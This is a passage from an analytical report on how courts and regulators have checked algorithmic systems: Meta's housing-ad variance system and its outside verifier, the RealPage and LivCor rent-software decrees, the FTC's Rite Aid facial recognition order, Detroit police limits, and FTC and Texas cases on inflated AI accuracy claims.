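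Meta measures that audience in impressions. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person, so somebody who sees an ad five times accounts for five. For each group *g*, the eligible ratio *E<sub>g</sub>* is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days. Heavy users of Facebook therefore count for more than occasional ones. The delivery ratio *D<sub>g</sub>* is the group's share of the impressions of the housing ad itself. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

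Variance = ½ Σ<sub>*g*</sub> |*E<sub>g</sub>* − *D<sub>g</sub>*|.

This is the smallest share of the ad's impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to make the ratios match. Meta calculates it separately for sex, which users report themselves, and for race.

Users do not report their race, so Meta estimates it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts with the racial make-up of people who share the user's surname and adjusts it for where each race tends to live. Suppose that 50% of people with a certain surname are white, 40% are Black and 10% belong to other groups, and that a Black American is four times as likely as anyone else to live in the user's ZIP code. Multiplying the Black share by four gives weights of 0.5, 1.6 and 0.1, so the probability that the user is Black is 1.6 divided by 2.2, or 73%. Meta assigns a race if its probability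 is over 50%. A higher cut-off would produce fewer mistakes but leave more people without an estimate.

Meta then adds random noise to the counts for each group, using a technique called differential privacy. The noise should make it hard for anyone who sees the totals to work out a particular user's estimated race. The system uses only these noisy counts to calculate the variance.

The final step changes who sees the ad. Facebook holds an auction for each advertising slot, and the winner is the ad with the highest total value:

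Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. For example, an apartment ad with a bid of $2, an action rate of 1% and a quality score of 0.010 has a total value of 0.030, and loses to a rival worth 0.033. If the Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.034 and the apartment ad wins. The system raises bids for viewers who would probably bring the delivered audience closer to the eligible one, and lowers bids for others. A machine-learning model determines each adjustment from the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer that leaves out her race and sex. Advertisers never learn what the adjustments were or what they cost.

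### One advertisement measured against the targets

The January 2023 agreement sets two limits on variance, 10% and 5%, and targets for the share of housing ads that must fall within each. Meta and the Justice Department call this share coverage. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. There are separate targets for sex and race, and for ads with at least 300 impressions and ads with more than 1,000.

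An invented ad for an apartment gets 2,000 impressions:

| Group | Share of eligible impressions | Impressions of the ad | Share of the ad's impressions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1,360 | 68% | 8 points |
| Black | 20% | 280 | 14% | 6 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 260 | 13% | 2 points |
| Other | 5% | 100 | 5% | 0 points |

The gaps add up to 16 points, and the variance by race is half that, or 8%. To eliminate this variance, Meta would have to move 160 impressions from white users to Black and Hispanic users. The ad is within the 10% limit but not the 5% limit. If women make up 55% of the eligible impressions and 59% of the ad's impressions, the variance by sex is 4%, which is within both limits.

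No single ad can put Meta in breach, because the decree sets a target for the share of ads that must comply. By the end of 2023, 81.0% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance of 10% or less by race. If Meta ran 10,000 such ads in four months, 1,900 of them could have had a variance of any size.

The formula also gives little protection to small groups. If Black users make up 8% of the eligible impressions and are never shown the ad, the variance can be as low as 8%, which is within the 10% limit. The impact ratio that New York City uses for hiring software would be zero in that case, because it divides one group's rate by another's.

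### What Guidehouse checked

The settlement required an outside reviewer to verify Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, and the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. This made Guidehouse more independent than an auditor whom a company picks alone, but it still depended on Meta for its fee.

Guidehouse found that Meta met every target. The figures below show the percentage of housing ads within each limit for four periods, with the target in parentheses. They come from Guidehouse's first (2023), second (2023), fourth (2024) and fifth (2024) *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports.

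| Measure | Jan.–Apr. 2023 | May–Aug. 2023 | Jan.–Apr. 2024 | May–Aug. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, within 10% | 87.6 (80.6) | 93.5 (84.8) | 94.2 (90.2) | 93.7 (90.2) |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.1 (68.5) | 86.7 (73.4) | 84.2 (78.3) | 86.3 (78.3) |
| Race, within 10% | 75.6 (69.7) | 80.1 (74.0) | 81.4 (80.1) | 83.8 (80.1) |
| Race, within 5% | 52.1 (48.5) | 57.6 (52.6) | 59.5 (56.8) | 64.0 (56.8) |
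| **More than 1,000 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, within 10% | 89.7 (82.6) | 94.5 (87.2) | 95.5 (91.7) | 95.1 (91.7) |
| Sex, within 5% | 81.6 (73.2) | 89.1 (79.1) | 87.5 (84.5) | 89.0 (84.5) |
| Race, within 10% | 77.2 (72.2) | 81.0 (76.1) | 82.9 (81.0) | 85.5 (81.0) |
| Race, within 5% | 56.7 (54.3) | 61.6 (57.5) | 64.3 (61.0) | 68.8 (61.0) |

Guidehouse also verified Meta's compliance for September to December 2023. Meta had already met or beaten every final target by August 2023, so the last increase in the targets required no further improvement. Delivery by race kept improving anyway, and by mid-2024 Meta was well ahead of its targets.

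In each of these reports, Guidehouse's calculation matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse calculated the variance from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, then counted the ads within each limit. The match therefore shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that it had counted the impressions correctly or put people in the right groups.

Guidehouse could not get data on individual users, so it tested those earlier steps with invented users and ads. It ran this data through its own version of the calculation, and Meta ran it through the real one. In the first test, the privacy noise raised the average variance by race from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads with a variance within 5% from 54.2% to 32.9%. When Meta ran the calculation 30 times on the same impressions, the result for one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%.

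On average, the noise made Meta's results look worse. Variance cannot fall below zero, so random errors in the counts of a well-balanced ad can only raise it. Guidehouse later identified two exceptions. Noise can improve the results if more ads lie just above a limit than just below it, which was not the case in mid-2024. It can also improve them if many ads have few impressions, because Meta does not let a noisy count go below zero. Guidehouse accepted that practice as reasonable and consistent with the settlement.

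Meta samples up to several thousand people from the eligible audience instead of counting everyone. Because of storage limits, it does not keep the full audience, so nobody can check the sample against it later. In the second report, Guidehouse tested the sampling with invented data. It found that 39.2% of ads were within 5% by race when it used the full audience and 43.6% when it used Meta's samples, so sampling made the result look 4.4 points better. Meta's actual results for larger ads in that period beat the equivalent target by 4.1 points, which is less than the difference sampling made in the test.

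The invented ads differed from real ones, so this comparison does not show that Meta missed a target. Guidehouse concluded that the samples were large enough because their margin of error was no more than 5 percentage points, which takes a sample of 385 people. That standard is common in opinion polls, but it is loose for deciding whether an ad's variance is above or below 5%, because the margin can be as wide as the limit itself. Meta's usual minimum of 4,500 people gives a margin of about 1.5 points.

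The reviews uncovered faults. Guidehouse's questions about sampling led Meta to discover that its software had drawn some samples that were too small, and Meta replaced the software in January 2024. The fourth report noted that Meta had left out some housing ads that also carried another label, such as employment. Guidehouse added them back and found that Meta still met the targets. In both cases, Guidehouse compared the largest possible error with Meta's margin over the target, which is a sound way to decide whether a fault matters.

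It is unclear whether Guidehouse could have demanded more. The Justice Department announced that Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance and that the court would settle disputes over that information. Imana and colleagues describe a narrower role in practice, in which Guidehouse received totals, had no privileged access to Meta's internal data, bought no test ads and got no information about costs. They also write that Meta did not tell Guidehouse the strength of the noise added to protect privacy, although according to Guidehouse's fifth report, the January 2023 agreement defines the noise settings.

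### Whether delivery became fairer

Guidehouse compared Meta's results with the targets, not with what would have happened without the new system. Imana and colleagues made that second comparison from outside Meta by running each ad twice, once with the system and once without. They switched the system on by labeling an ad as housing. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

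The tests used 36 pairs of ads, 18 to measure variance by race and 18 to measure variance by sex. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for a day. In all 18 race tests, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, it fell below 5%. There was less variance to reduce for sex, since it was under 5% without the system in 15 of 18 tests.

This is good evidence that the system worked as designed, but it has one weakness. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on. This method assumes the system hits its goal on average, so it may make those ads look closer to the goal than they were. However, a separate estimate, based on how many people on each list Facebook had matched to accounts, gave nearly the same figures, such as a Black share of 43% compared with 42% from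 the average.

With the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. Some of the gain in equality came from showing the ad to fewer people in the favored group without showing it to more people in the other, which does not help a renter who never sees an apartment ad. In four of the six tests with the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both groups.

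Imana and colleagues also tested whether that cost was unavoidable by trying a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally among four separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Ordinary advertisers seldom know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget for them. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal audiences. Still, the experiment suggests that Meta could have met the settlement's goal at a lower cost to advertisers.

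Meta's own account is more favorable. Austin (2023), one of the company's lawyers, wrote in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the system helped distribute ads more equitably, and cited Guidehouse's reports as confirmation that it had met the agreed standards. Both claims are compatible with the outside findings, since the agreed standards do not cover reach or price. Austin added that approaches to fairness in advertising were still evolving.

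Meta also extended the system to job and credit ads in October 2023, which the settlement did not require. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair-product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% it had without a label. That result comes from one ad and three audiences, but the difference was consistent. Meta seems to have applied the system more weakly to job and credit ads, for which no court order sets a target.

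### June 27, 2026

The court's supervision was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse, the latest covering May to August 2024. The page therefore doesn't show how Meta performed in the remaining almost 22 months, or whether the court did anything when the term ended. Unless the court extended the term, Meta's duty to meet the targets expired that day. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but to enforce it the government would have to prove discrimination rather than show that Meta had missed a target. Meta is still under other supervision. Its 2026 settlement over teenagers, for example, includes five years of independent auditing, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

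### Limits on the data behind rents

RealPage's software recommends a rent for each apartment. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company and several large landlords in federal court in North Carolina. The plaintiffs alleged that competing landlords had used software that drew on one another's confidential information, in violation of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against agreements that restrain competition. If competing landlords all give their private figures to one program and follow its recommendations, they may be able to raise rents together without communicating directly.

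In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage. The settlement would bar the company's software from using competitors' nonpublic data when recommending rents, and would let RealPage train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance.

The landlords' judgments contain similar limits. LivCor, a landlord with its own pricing software, agreed to a federal judgment that the Justice Department proposed in December 2025, and then to one with nine states. The states' version, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026), was filed on June 18, 2026, and takes effect when the court enters it. LivCor denies wrongdoing and agreed to pay the states $7 million. It also promised not to seek changes to the terms later on grounds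 of hardship, a common reason for modifying a decree.

The judgment covers both stages at which data can influence a price:

- **When the software recommends a rent**, it may not use nonpublic data from other companies in any way. It also may not combine nonpublic data from buildings that LivCor manages for different owners.
- **When LivCor trains the software**, it may not use other companies' nonpublic data at all. It may not pool rents, discounts or occupancy rates across different owners, but it may pool other information to model supply and demand.

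Nonpublic data include the rents tenants actually pay, discounts, applications, vacancies and lease expiration dates. Advertised rents are public, as is anything a landlord would tell someone who presents as a prospective renter. The software may therefore still use competitors' prices, but only those an apartment seeker could find.

LivCor may use another company's software under comparable limits, with 30 days' notice to the states. That software must not reward LivCor for accepting its recommendations. It also must not limit how far a recommended rent can fall, unless LivCor sets the limit manually from permitted data. These rules govern the software's design, but they too do not specify what the rent should be.

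Who certifies the software LivCor uses depends on the vendor and, for RealPage's software, on the status of RealPage's own decree. Other vendors certify that their own software complies. LivCor needs no certificate for RealPage's software once the court has entered RealPage's decree, because that decree then governs the product. While the decree is only proposed, RealPage certifies its own software. If the settlement with RealPage fails and no decree is pending, a monitor appointed under the federal LivCor judgment must certify the software, which is the most independent of these checks.

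### Which rule is easier to verify, and which to evade

A rule about a system's results is easier to verify than a rule about the data it uses. Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system with cheap ads and public voter records, without the company's code or permission. Nobody can test a rule about data this way, because a recommended rent of $1,850 looks the same whether the software used a rival's private leases or only the rents on a public website.

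An auditor with access to the software could copy the system, alter one landlord's confidential records, and see whether the rent it recommends to another landlord changes. If it does, the software is using forbidden data. It is harder to check whether the model was trained on such data, because data used months ago may have left only faint traces in its weights. The auditor would need complete records of what the developers used, and those records come from the company she is auditing. A vendor's certificate relies on the same records without an auditor's review.

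A rule about results is also easier to satisfy without achieving its purpose. Meta's targets count impressions, not people. Imana and colleagues point out that if an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its delivery counts as equal by sex, although a hundred times as many men have seen it. The targets also give an ad with a thousand impressions the same weight as an ad with a million. Using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads, the researchers calculated that a company allowed to exempt 19% of its ads could exempt 79% of all impressions by choosing the ads shown most often.

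There is no evidence that Meta did this. Ads with more than 1,000 impressions did slightly better than the wider group in every period with available figures, though the over-1,000 category is too broad to show much about the very largest campaigns. A better-drafted order could close both gaps by counting people reached and setting separate targets for large and small ads.

A company subject to a rule about data can secretly use what it promised not to use, or it can obey the rule and produce much the same result with other information. The latter happened at Facebook after 2019, when advertisers lost the ability to target by age, gender and ZIP code but the skew in ad delivery persisted. Landlords could do something similar with advertised rents, which reveal a good deal about a local market. Several pricing programs that all track those rents might settle on similar high prices.

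The LivCor judgment does close the more obvious loopholes. For example, its definition of pricing software excludes ordinary spreadsheets, but a separate clause forbids LivCor to use competitors' private data in setting rents, even if an employee gets the data by telephone or keeps them in a spreadsheet. This kind of ban is also well suited to court enforcement, because a single proven use of forbidden data is a breach, whereas a single badly skewed ad is not, and a clear prohibition leaves less room for the "fair ground of doubt" that defeats a finding of contempt.

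The law explains much of the difference between the two approaches. The Fair Housing Act case concerned unequal delivery of ads, so measuring delivery made sense. Antitrust law forbids competitors to coordinate, but a landlord acting alone may charge as much as tenants will pay, so a court has no correct rent to write into an order. It could still have a monitor measure rents without capping them. If a program's recommendations barely changed after it lost access to competing landlords' data, either the data had never mattered much or the program was still getting the same information another way, and the monitor would have reason to investigate.

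## Orders on facial recognition and on false accuracy claims

The decrees on Meta and LivCor let each company keep its software within limits. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further and proposed to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The FTC and the state of Texas have also acted against companies that advertised levels of accuracy they could not support. In most of these cases, nobody had properly measured how often the system was wrong before using it on people or selling it.

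### Face matching in Rite Aid's stores

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. Employees built a watchlist from pictures of people they believed had stolen or tried to steal. Many of the pictures were blurry stills from security cameras or phone photos. The company told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to tens of thousands of people. When the software matched a shopper to the list, it alerted employees on their phones. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which according to the FTC meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the system and told employees not to mention it.

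The company never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy, although the vendor's terms disclaimed any warranty that it worked. It did not ask the second vendor either, although it knew about false matches by then. It also kept no reliable record of which alerts were wrong, so nobody can now calculate the error rate.

Even a very accurate matcher can produce mostly false alerts if the watchlist is long. Let *f* be the chance that the software wrongly matches a shopper to any one picture, and *N* the number of pictures. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent shopper sets off an alert is

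1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If facial recognition software makes one false match in every 20 million comparisons and checks each shopper against a watchlist of 20,000 pictures, about one innocent shopper in a thousand will set off an alert. A store with a thousand shoppers a day would then get about one false alert a day. If someone on the list comes in once a week, seven in eight alerts are false. Cutting the list to 200 local pictures would reduce the false alerts to about one every hundred days. Rite Aid's software, by contrast, sometimes matched shoppers to people enrolled thousands of miles away.

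Rite Aid could have found many of its system's errors without laboratory tests. During one five-day period, the system reported the same person more than 900 times in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. A picture that employees in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020 produced over 1,000 alerts in the following months, nearly 5% of the system's total for the period, and 99% of that picture's alerts came from around Los Angeles. Sorting the alerts by picture would have shown that most of these had to be wrong.

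The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods than in mainly white ones. This compares store locations rather than the race of the people misidentified, so it is indirect evidence of racial bias in the software. It is better evidence of who was harmed by the false matches, which led employees to follow shoppers, search them, accuse them in front of their children and make some leave without their medicine.

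According to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*, Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot program in a limited number of stores. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true.

### The ban, and the tests before any later use

A judge signed Rite Aid's settlement with the FTC on February 23, 2024. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2024) includes the FTC's detailed order as an attachment. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in any shop or on any retail website for five years. The company had already stopped using it in 2020, so the ban changed little in practice.

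The conditions for starting again were much more demanding, and they also covered other biometric systems, such as voice recognition. Rite Aid would have to:

- test the system before using it and at least once a year afterwards, in conditions close to those in the stores and with people who had agreed to take part;
- measure how often it was wrong, checking its matches against other evidence such as identity documents, and whether the rate differed by race, sex, age or disability;
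- review the watchlist every month and remove any picture linked to two or more wrong results;
- tell people when it added them to the list or acted on an alert, unless that would be unsafe, and investigate their complaints.

Anyone on the list could also ask for a copy of the picture. That would partly answer Stewart's objection that most rules on algorithms give people an explanation but no evidence with which to dispute it.

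Rite Aid had to switch the system off if it lacked "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the results were likely to be accurate. The order defines such evidence as objective work by qualified people, using methods that their profession accepts. It sets no maximum error rate, and "likely to be accurate" can refer either to the share of shoppers the software is right about or to the share of its alerts that are right. Software may be right about 99.9% of shoppers and still wrong in most of its alerts, as in the example above. The share of alerts that are right matters more to a shopper whom an employee has stopped at the door.

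The order required an outside assessor, but only for information security. The FTC had accused Rite Aid of breaking a 2010 order on protecting customers' data, partly because it had vetted many of its suppliers only through conversations. The new assessor needed the FTC's approval, had to report every two years for 20 years, and could not withhold documents from the agency by claiming they were trade secrets. The assessor also could not rely mainly on management's word, and had to state how many hours each member of the assessment team had worked. These terms were stricter than Guidehouse's at Meta. But the tests of face matching, the main subject of the complaint, would have gone to Rite Aid's own board.

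### How model deletion works

Rite Aid had 45 days to destroy the photographs and videos it had used for facial recognition, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC had imposed it before, for example in 2021 on Everalbum, a photo-storage app that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures.

A company that deleted only the photographs would keep much of their value. Facial recognition software turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares templates instead of pictures, so a company that kept the templates could still match faces. If it had also trained the software on the pictures, they would have changed the model's weights, and nobody can simply subtract one person's photograph from those. A developer can retrain the model without the forbidden pictures, which is expensive,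 or try to make it "unlearn" them, which is hard to prove. Destroying the whole model avoids both problems.

Proving that no copy survives is still hard. Models and templates are ordinary files, which staff can copy to a backup, a laptop or a supplier's server in minutes. A developer can also train a new model to imitate the old one's answers, then delete the old one. An auditor with access to a suspect model can look for signs that it learned from particular pictures, such as handling them unusually well. But she needs the pictures for that test, and the order required Rite Aid to destroy them. A better order would have an outsider list the files before deletion, with a digital fingerprint of each, and keep a small sealed sample for later tests.

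Rite Aid's order instead relied on a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The company also had to tell outside firms that had received the pictures to delete them, demand written confirmation, and send the replies to the FTC. The order exempted government bodies, so police forces could keep any pictures Rite Aid had given them. The threat of prosecution gives an executive a strong reason to be careful, but she can't report a copy she doesn't know about.

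### What the bankruptcy left of the order

Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the FTC sued. Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but not a regulator's action to enforce the law. The settlement contained no fine and expressly allowed the bankruptcy court to distribute all the company's assets to its creditors.

The company filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and closed its last 89 stores that autumn (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). CVS acquired 63 stores in Idaho, Oregon and Washington and the prescription files of 626 pharmacies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The order binds Rite Aid's "successors and assigns", but a company that buys some of a bankrupt rival's stores and files does not usually inherit its legal duties. The five-year ban was due to last until about 2029, but with no Rite Aid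 stores left, it has almost no practical effect. Rite Aid never had to show that a system could pass the required tests, though the deletion deadline did fall while the company was still operating.

### Detroit's limits on police searches

Detroit police used the same kind of software to identify suspects, and a man they wrongly arrested obtained tighter rules for it than the FTC could have imposed, since the agency regulates businesses, not police departments. Someone stole watches from a Shinola store in 2018, and a facial recognition search produced Robert Williams as a possible match. Detectives then showed six photographs to a person who had seen only the security video, and that person picked Williams, according to BridgeDetroit. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reported that police arrested him in 2020.

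The lineup that seemed to confirm the match was hardly an independent check on it. The software searches the database for whoever looks most like the suspect, so a witness who compares that face with the same video will tend to make the same mistake.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city paid him $300,000. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) lets the court enforce the agreement for four years, so Williams can return to the same judge if the city breaks it. During that period, the city may not weaken the protections it added to its policies on facial recognition and lineups.

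The most important rule is meant to keep a lineup from falsely confirming a mistaken face match. Police may not arrest anyone or ask for a warrant based only on a face match and a lineup. They need other reliable evidence, such as DNA or telephone records. They also need independent evidence before they put the person in a photo lineup. The witness must have seen the suspect in person, and the officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect's.

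Officers may run a facial recognition search only for a serious violent crime or a first-degree home invasion. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve any lead. Their report must describe flaws in the original photo and give the number and dates of the other photos of the same person in the database. If the database contains four photos of a man and the software matched only one, his lawyer has a reason to question the match. The report goes to the prosecutor if the case leads to charges.

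Searches have since become rare. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) counts 102 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. BridgeDetroit reported nine in 2025, only one of which produced a lead. The department plausibly attributes the fall to the new policies, but it does not separate their effect from that of the publicity and lawsuits. Race has remained a concern. In 2023, 97 of the 102 searches used pictures of Black people, and all nine requests in 2025 were for Black men. These figures show who would be harmed by the software's mistakes, though not how often it made them.

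### The review of past arrests

The settlement also gave the police department's Civil Rights Division 180 days to find every arrest or warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. For each one, the division had to record whether detectives had used a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If they had no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The settlement's paragraph on this review did not require the department to tell the person arrested or to publish the results.

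The review was due by the end of 2024. In spring 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the review was complete, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. The public therefore does not know how many arrests lacked other evidence, or whether prosecutors reopened any cases. The department also said it had no statistics on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest, although the review was supposed to identify every such arrest over more than six years.

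In 2026 New York City's inspector general for the police published a review of the New York Police Department, which had run about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reported that about a third of the searches recorded by the Intelligence Division in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor. The inspectors also found 98 approved requests to search outside databases and no record of any refusal. They made 17 recommendations.

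Detroit has binding rules, but its police review their own old cases. New York has an outside inspector who publishes findings but can only recommend changes. Detroit's settlement would have been stronger if it had assigned the review to an outsider and set a date for publishing the findings. The judge can enforce the settlement until June 2028, but its text gives Williams's lawyers little basis for demanding a public report.

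### Evidence before the claim

Rite Aid's first vendor promised nothing about accuracy, but other sellers advertise precise figures. Since a 1972 case about Pfizer's advertisements for a sunburn remedy, the FTC has held that a factual claim about a product, such as an accuracy figure, implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. A seller without that basis has deceived the buyer, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

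The FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis for a claim by considering the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing, and how much evidence experts in the field would want. If an advertisement cites a particular level of proof, such as a test result, the seller must have at least that much.

The rule makes an investigation much easier because an agency can ask for the company's tests and judge whether they properly support the figure. To prove the figure false, it would need to run its own trial of the product. The rule also gives companies a reason to test before they advertise, though a company can escape it by claiming nothing. Regulators have extended similar duties to broader promises. Meta's 2026 judgment over teenagers, for example, bans misleading statements about safety.

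### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that the software generates. The two figures are the same number, so a reader would need to know how "critical" differs from "severe".

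If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had enough material for such a study. But if the reviewers missed half of the severe errors, the true rate would be twice what they found.

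The number of errors also depends on whether the rate applies to each statement or each summary. If it applies to each statement and a summary contains 50 statements, one summary in 2,000 could contain a severe error. A hospital that produces 2,000 summaries a week would then have one such error a week instead of about one a year.

The Texas attorney general concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. In September 2024 it signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a settlement in which a company promises the state that it will follow certain rules. Pieces paid no money. It must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

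A clear definition would help hospital buyers ask better questions, but they could not use it to check whether the number is right, and Pieces can choose to provide the definition instead of the audit. The agreement lasts five years, and the state can rescind it after one if the company asks, Pieces told The HIPAA Journal. The outside audit should have been compulsory because doctors use the product in treating patients.

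### Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado

The FTC brought three cases about products that detect or recognize things. All three companies settled.

Evolv sells security scanners to schools and stadiums. It advertised that the scanners used AI to find weapons while ignoring harmless items, and were more accurate than metal detectors. The FTC's November 2024 complaint cited an October 2022 stabbing at a school where the scanner had missed a seven-inch knife. When officials there raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a scanner that stopped every student would find every knife. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons or ignore other objects. It also required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts, a remedy that Pieces's customers did not get.

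IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software was among the most accurate on the market, had no racial or gender bias, and had been trained on millions of faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had trained it on pictures of only about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those pictures. The FTC also cited tests by NIST, the U.S. standards institute, in which the software was not among the hundred best on at least one measure and its error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The regulator could thus check the company's claims against an existing public test. IntelliVision may no longer make claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

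Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent tests on general writing had found 53% accuracy, which is little better than tossing a coin if half of the texts are by AI. The company had trained the model on academic writing but sold it for blog posts and many other kinds of text. High accuracy on one kind of text was weak evidence of accuracy on others, which is why Rite Aid's order required tests in realistic conditions. Workado must now have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim and keep that evidence. It also had to email its customers about the settlement, and it must report to the FTC on its compliance for four years.

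None of the three orders requires a minimum accuracy. Workado could lawfully keep selling a detector that was right 53% of the time, as long as it advertised the product truthfully. Truthful advertising may be enough when buyers can see the accuracy rate and choose another product. It does less for a student whose teacher accuses her of cheating based on the tool's result, since she didn't choose the tool and may never see the advertisement.

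### Why the FTC set aside its Rytr order

The FTC's own orders normally run for 20 years, but its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, lasted only one year. Rytr had offered a feature that wrote customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the feature's likely only use was to produce fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, as Hogan Lovells recounts. The Commission approved the final order that December over two dissents, banning Rytr from offering any such service.

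On December 22, 2025, the FTC withdrew the Rytr order. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two main reasons. First, the Commission found that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing itself, the feature had honest uses such as drafting a review for the customer to edit, and the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew of any fraud or even that anyone had published a fake review. The complaint also had not shown a likely injury to consumers that outweighed the tool's benefits. Second, the Commission found that an order without an underlying violation placed an undue burden on innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to review all its past orders for such burdens. According to Inside Privacy, this was the first order the FTC set aside under the plan.

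The legal objection to the first case has some force, because selling a tool that can be misused is not usually illegal. The 2024 majority's best answer was the volume of reviews. It is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need thousands, and the law covers practices that are likely to cause injury as well as those that already have. Whether that answer is good enough depends on how much a regulator may infer from usage records without tracing any published reviews.

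The procedure is more worrying for anyone who relies on such orders. The facts about Rytr had not changed. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024, was now the chairman, and he and one other Republican were the only members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Rytr agreed to end the order, so no party argued for keeping it. A company that wants to end a court's decree over the other side's objection has to persuade a judge that circumstances have changed, but the FTC needed only to decide that the public interest required ending the order. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes such reversals more likely when the presidency changes hands. Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner in that case, was one of the three who had approved the settlement with Rite Aid.

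Orders about accuracy claims look safer from reconsideration than bans on products. The FTC wrote in the Rytr decision that it would continue to pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, and it had brought the Workado case under Ferguson. The Evolv settlement is further protected because it went through a federal court. An order like Rite Aid's, which restricts how a business uses a technology, is closer to the kind that the FTC must reconsider under the AI Action Plan.

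## Driverless cars: Cruise's incomplete crash reports and Waymo's hired auditors

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Under a standing order issued in June 2021, they must describe what happened before, during and after the impact. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of two of these reports. Its rival Waymo is subject to the same order and has also hired auditors to examine its safety procedures.

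### How the car dragged a pedestrian

After the crash, Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had told regulators. Cruise also hired the engineering firm Exponent to explain the car's behavior. The two reports give the fullest account of what happened, and Cruise filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

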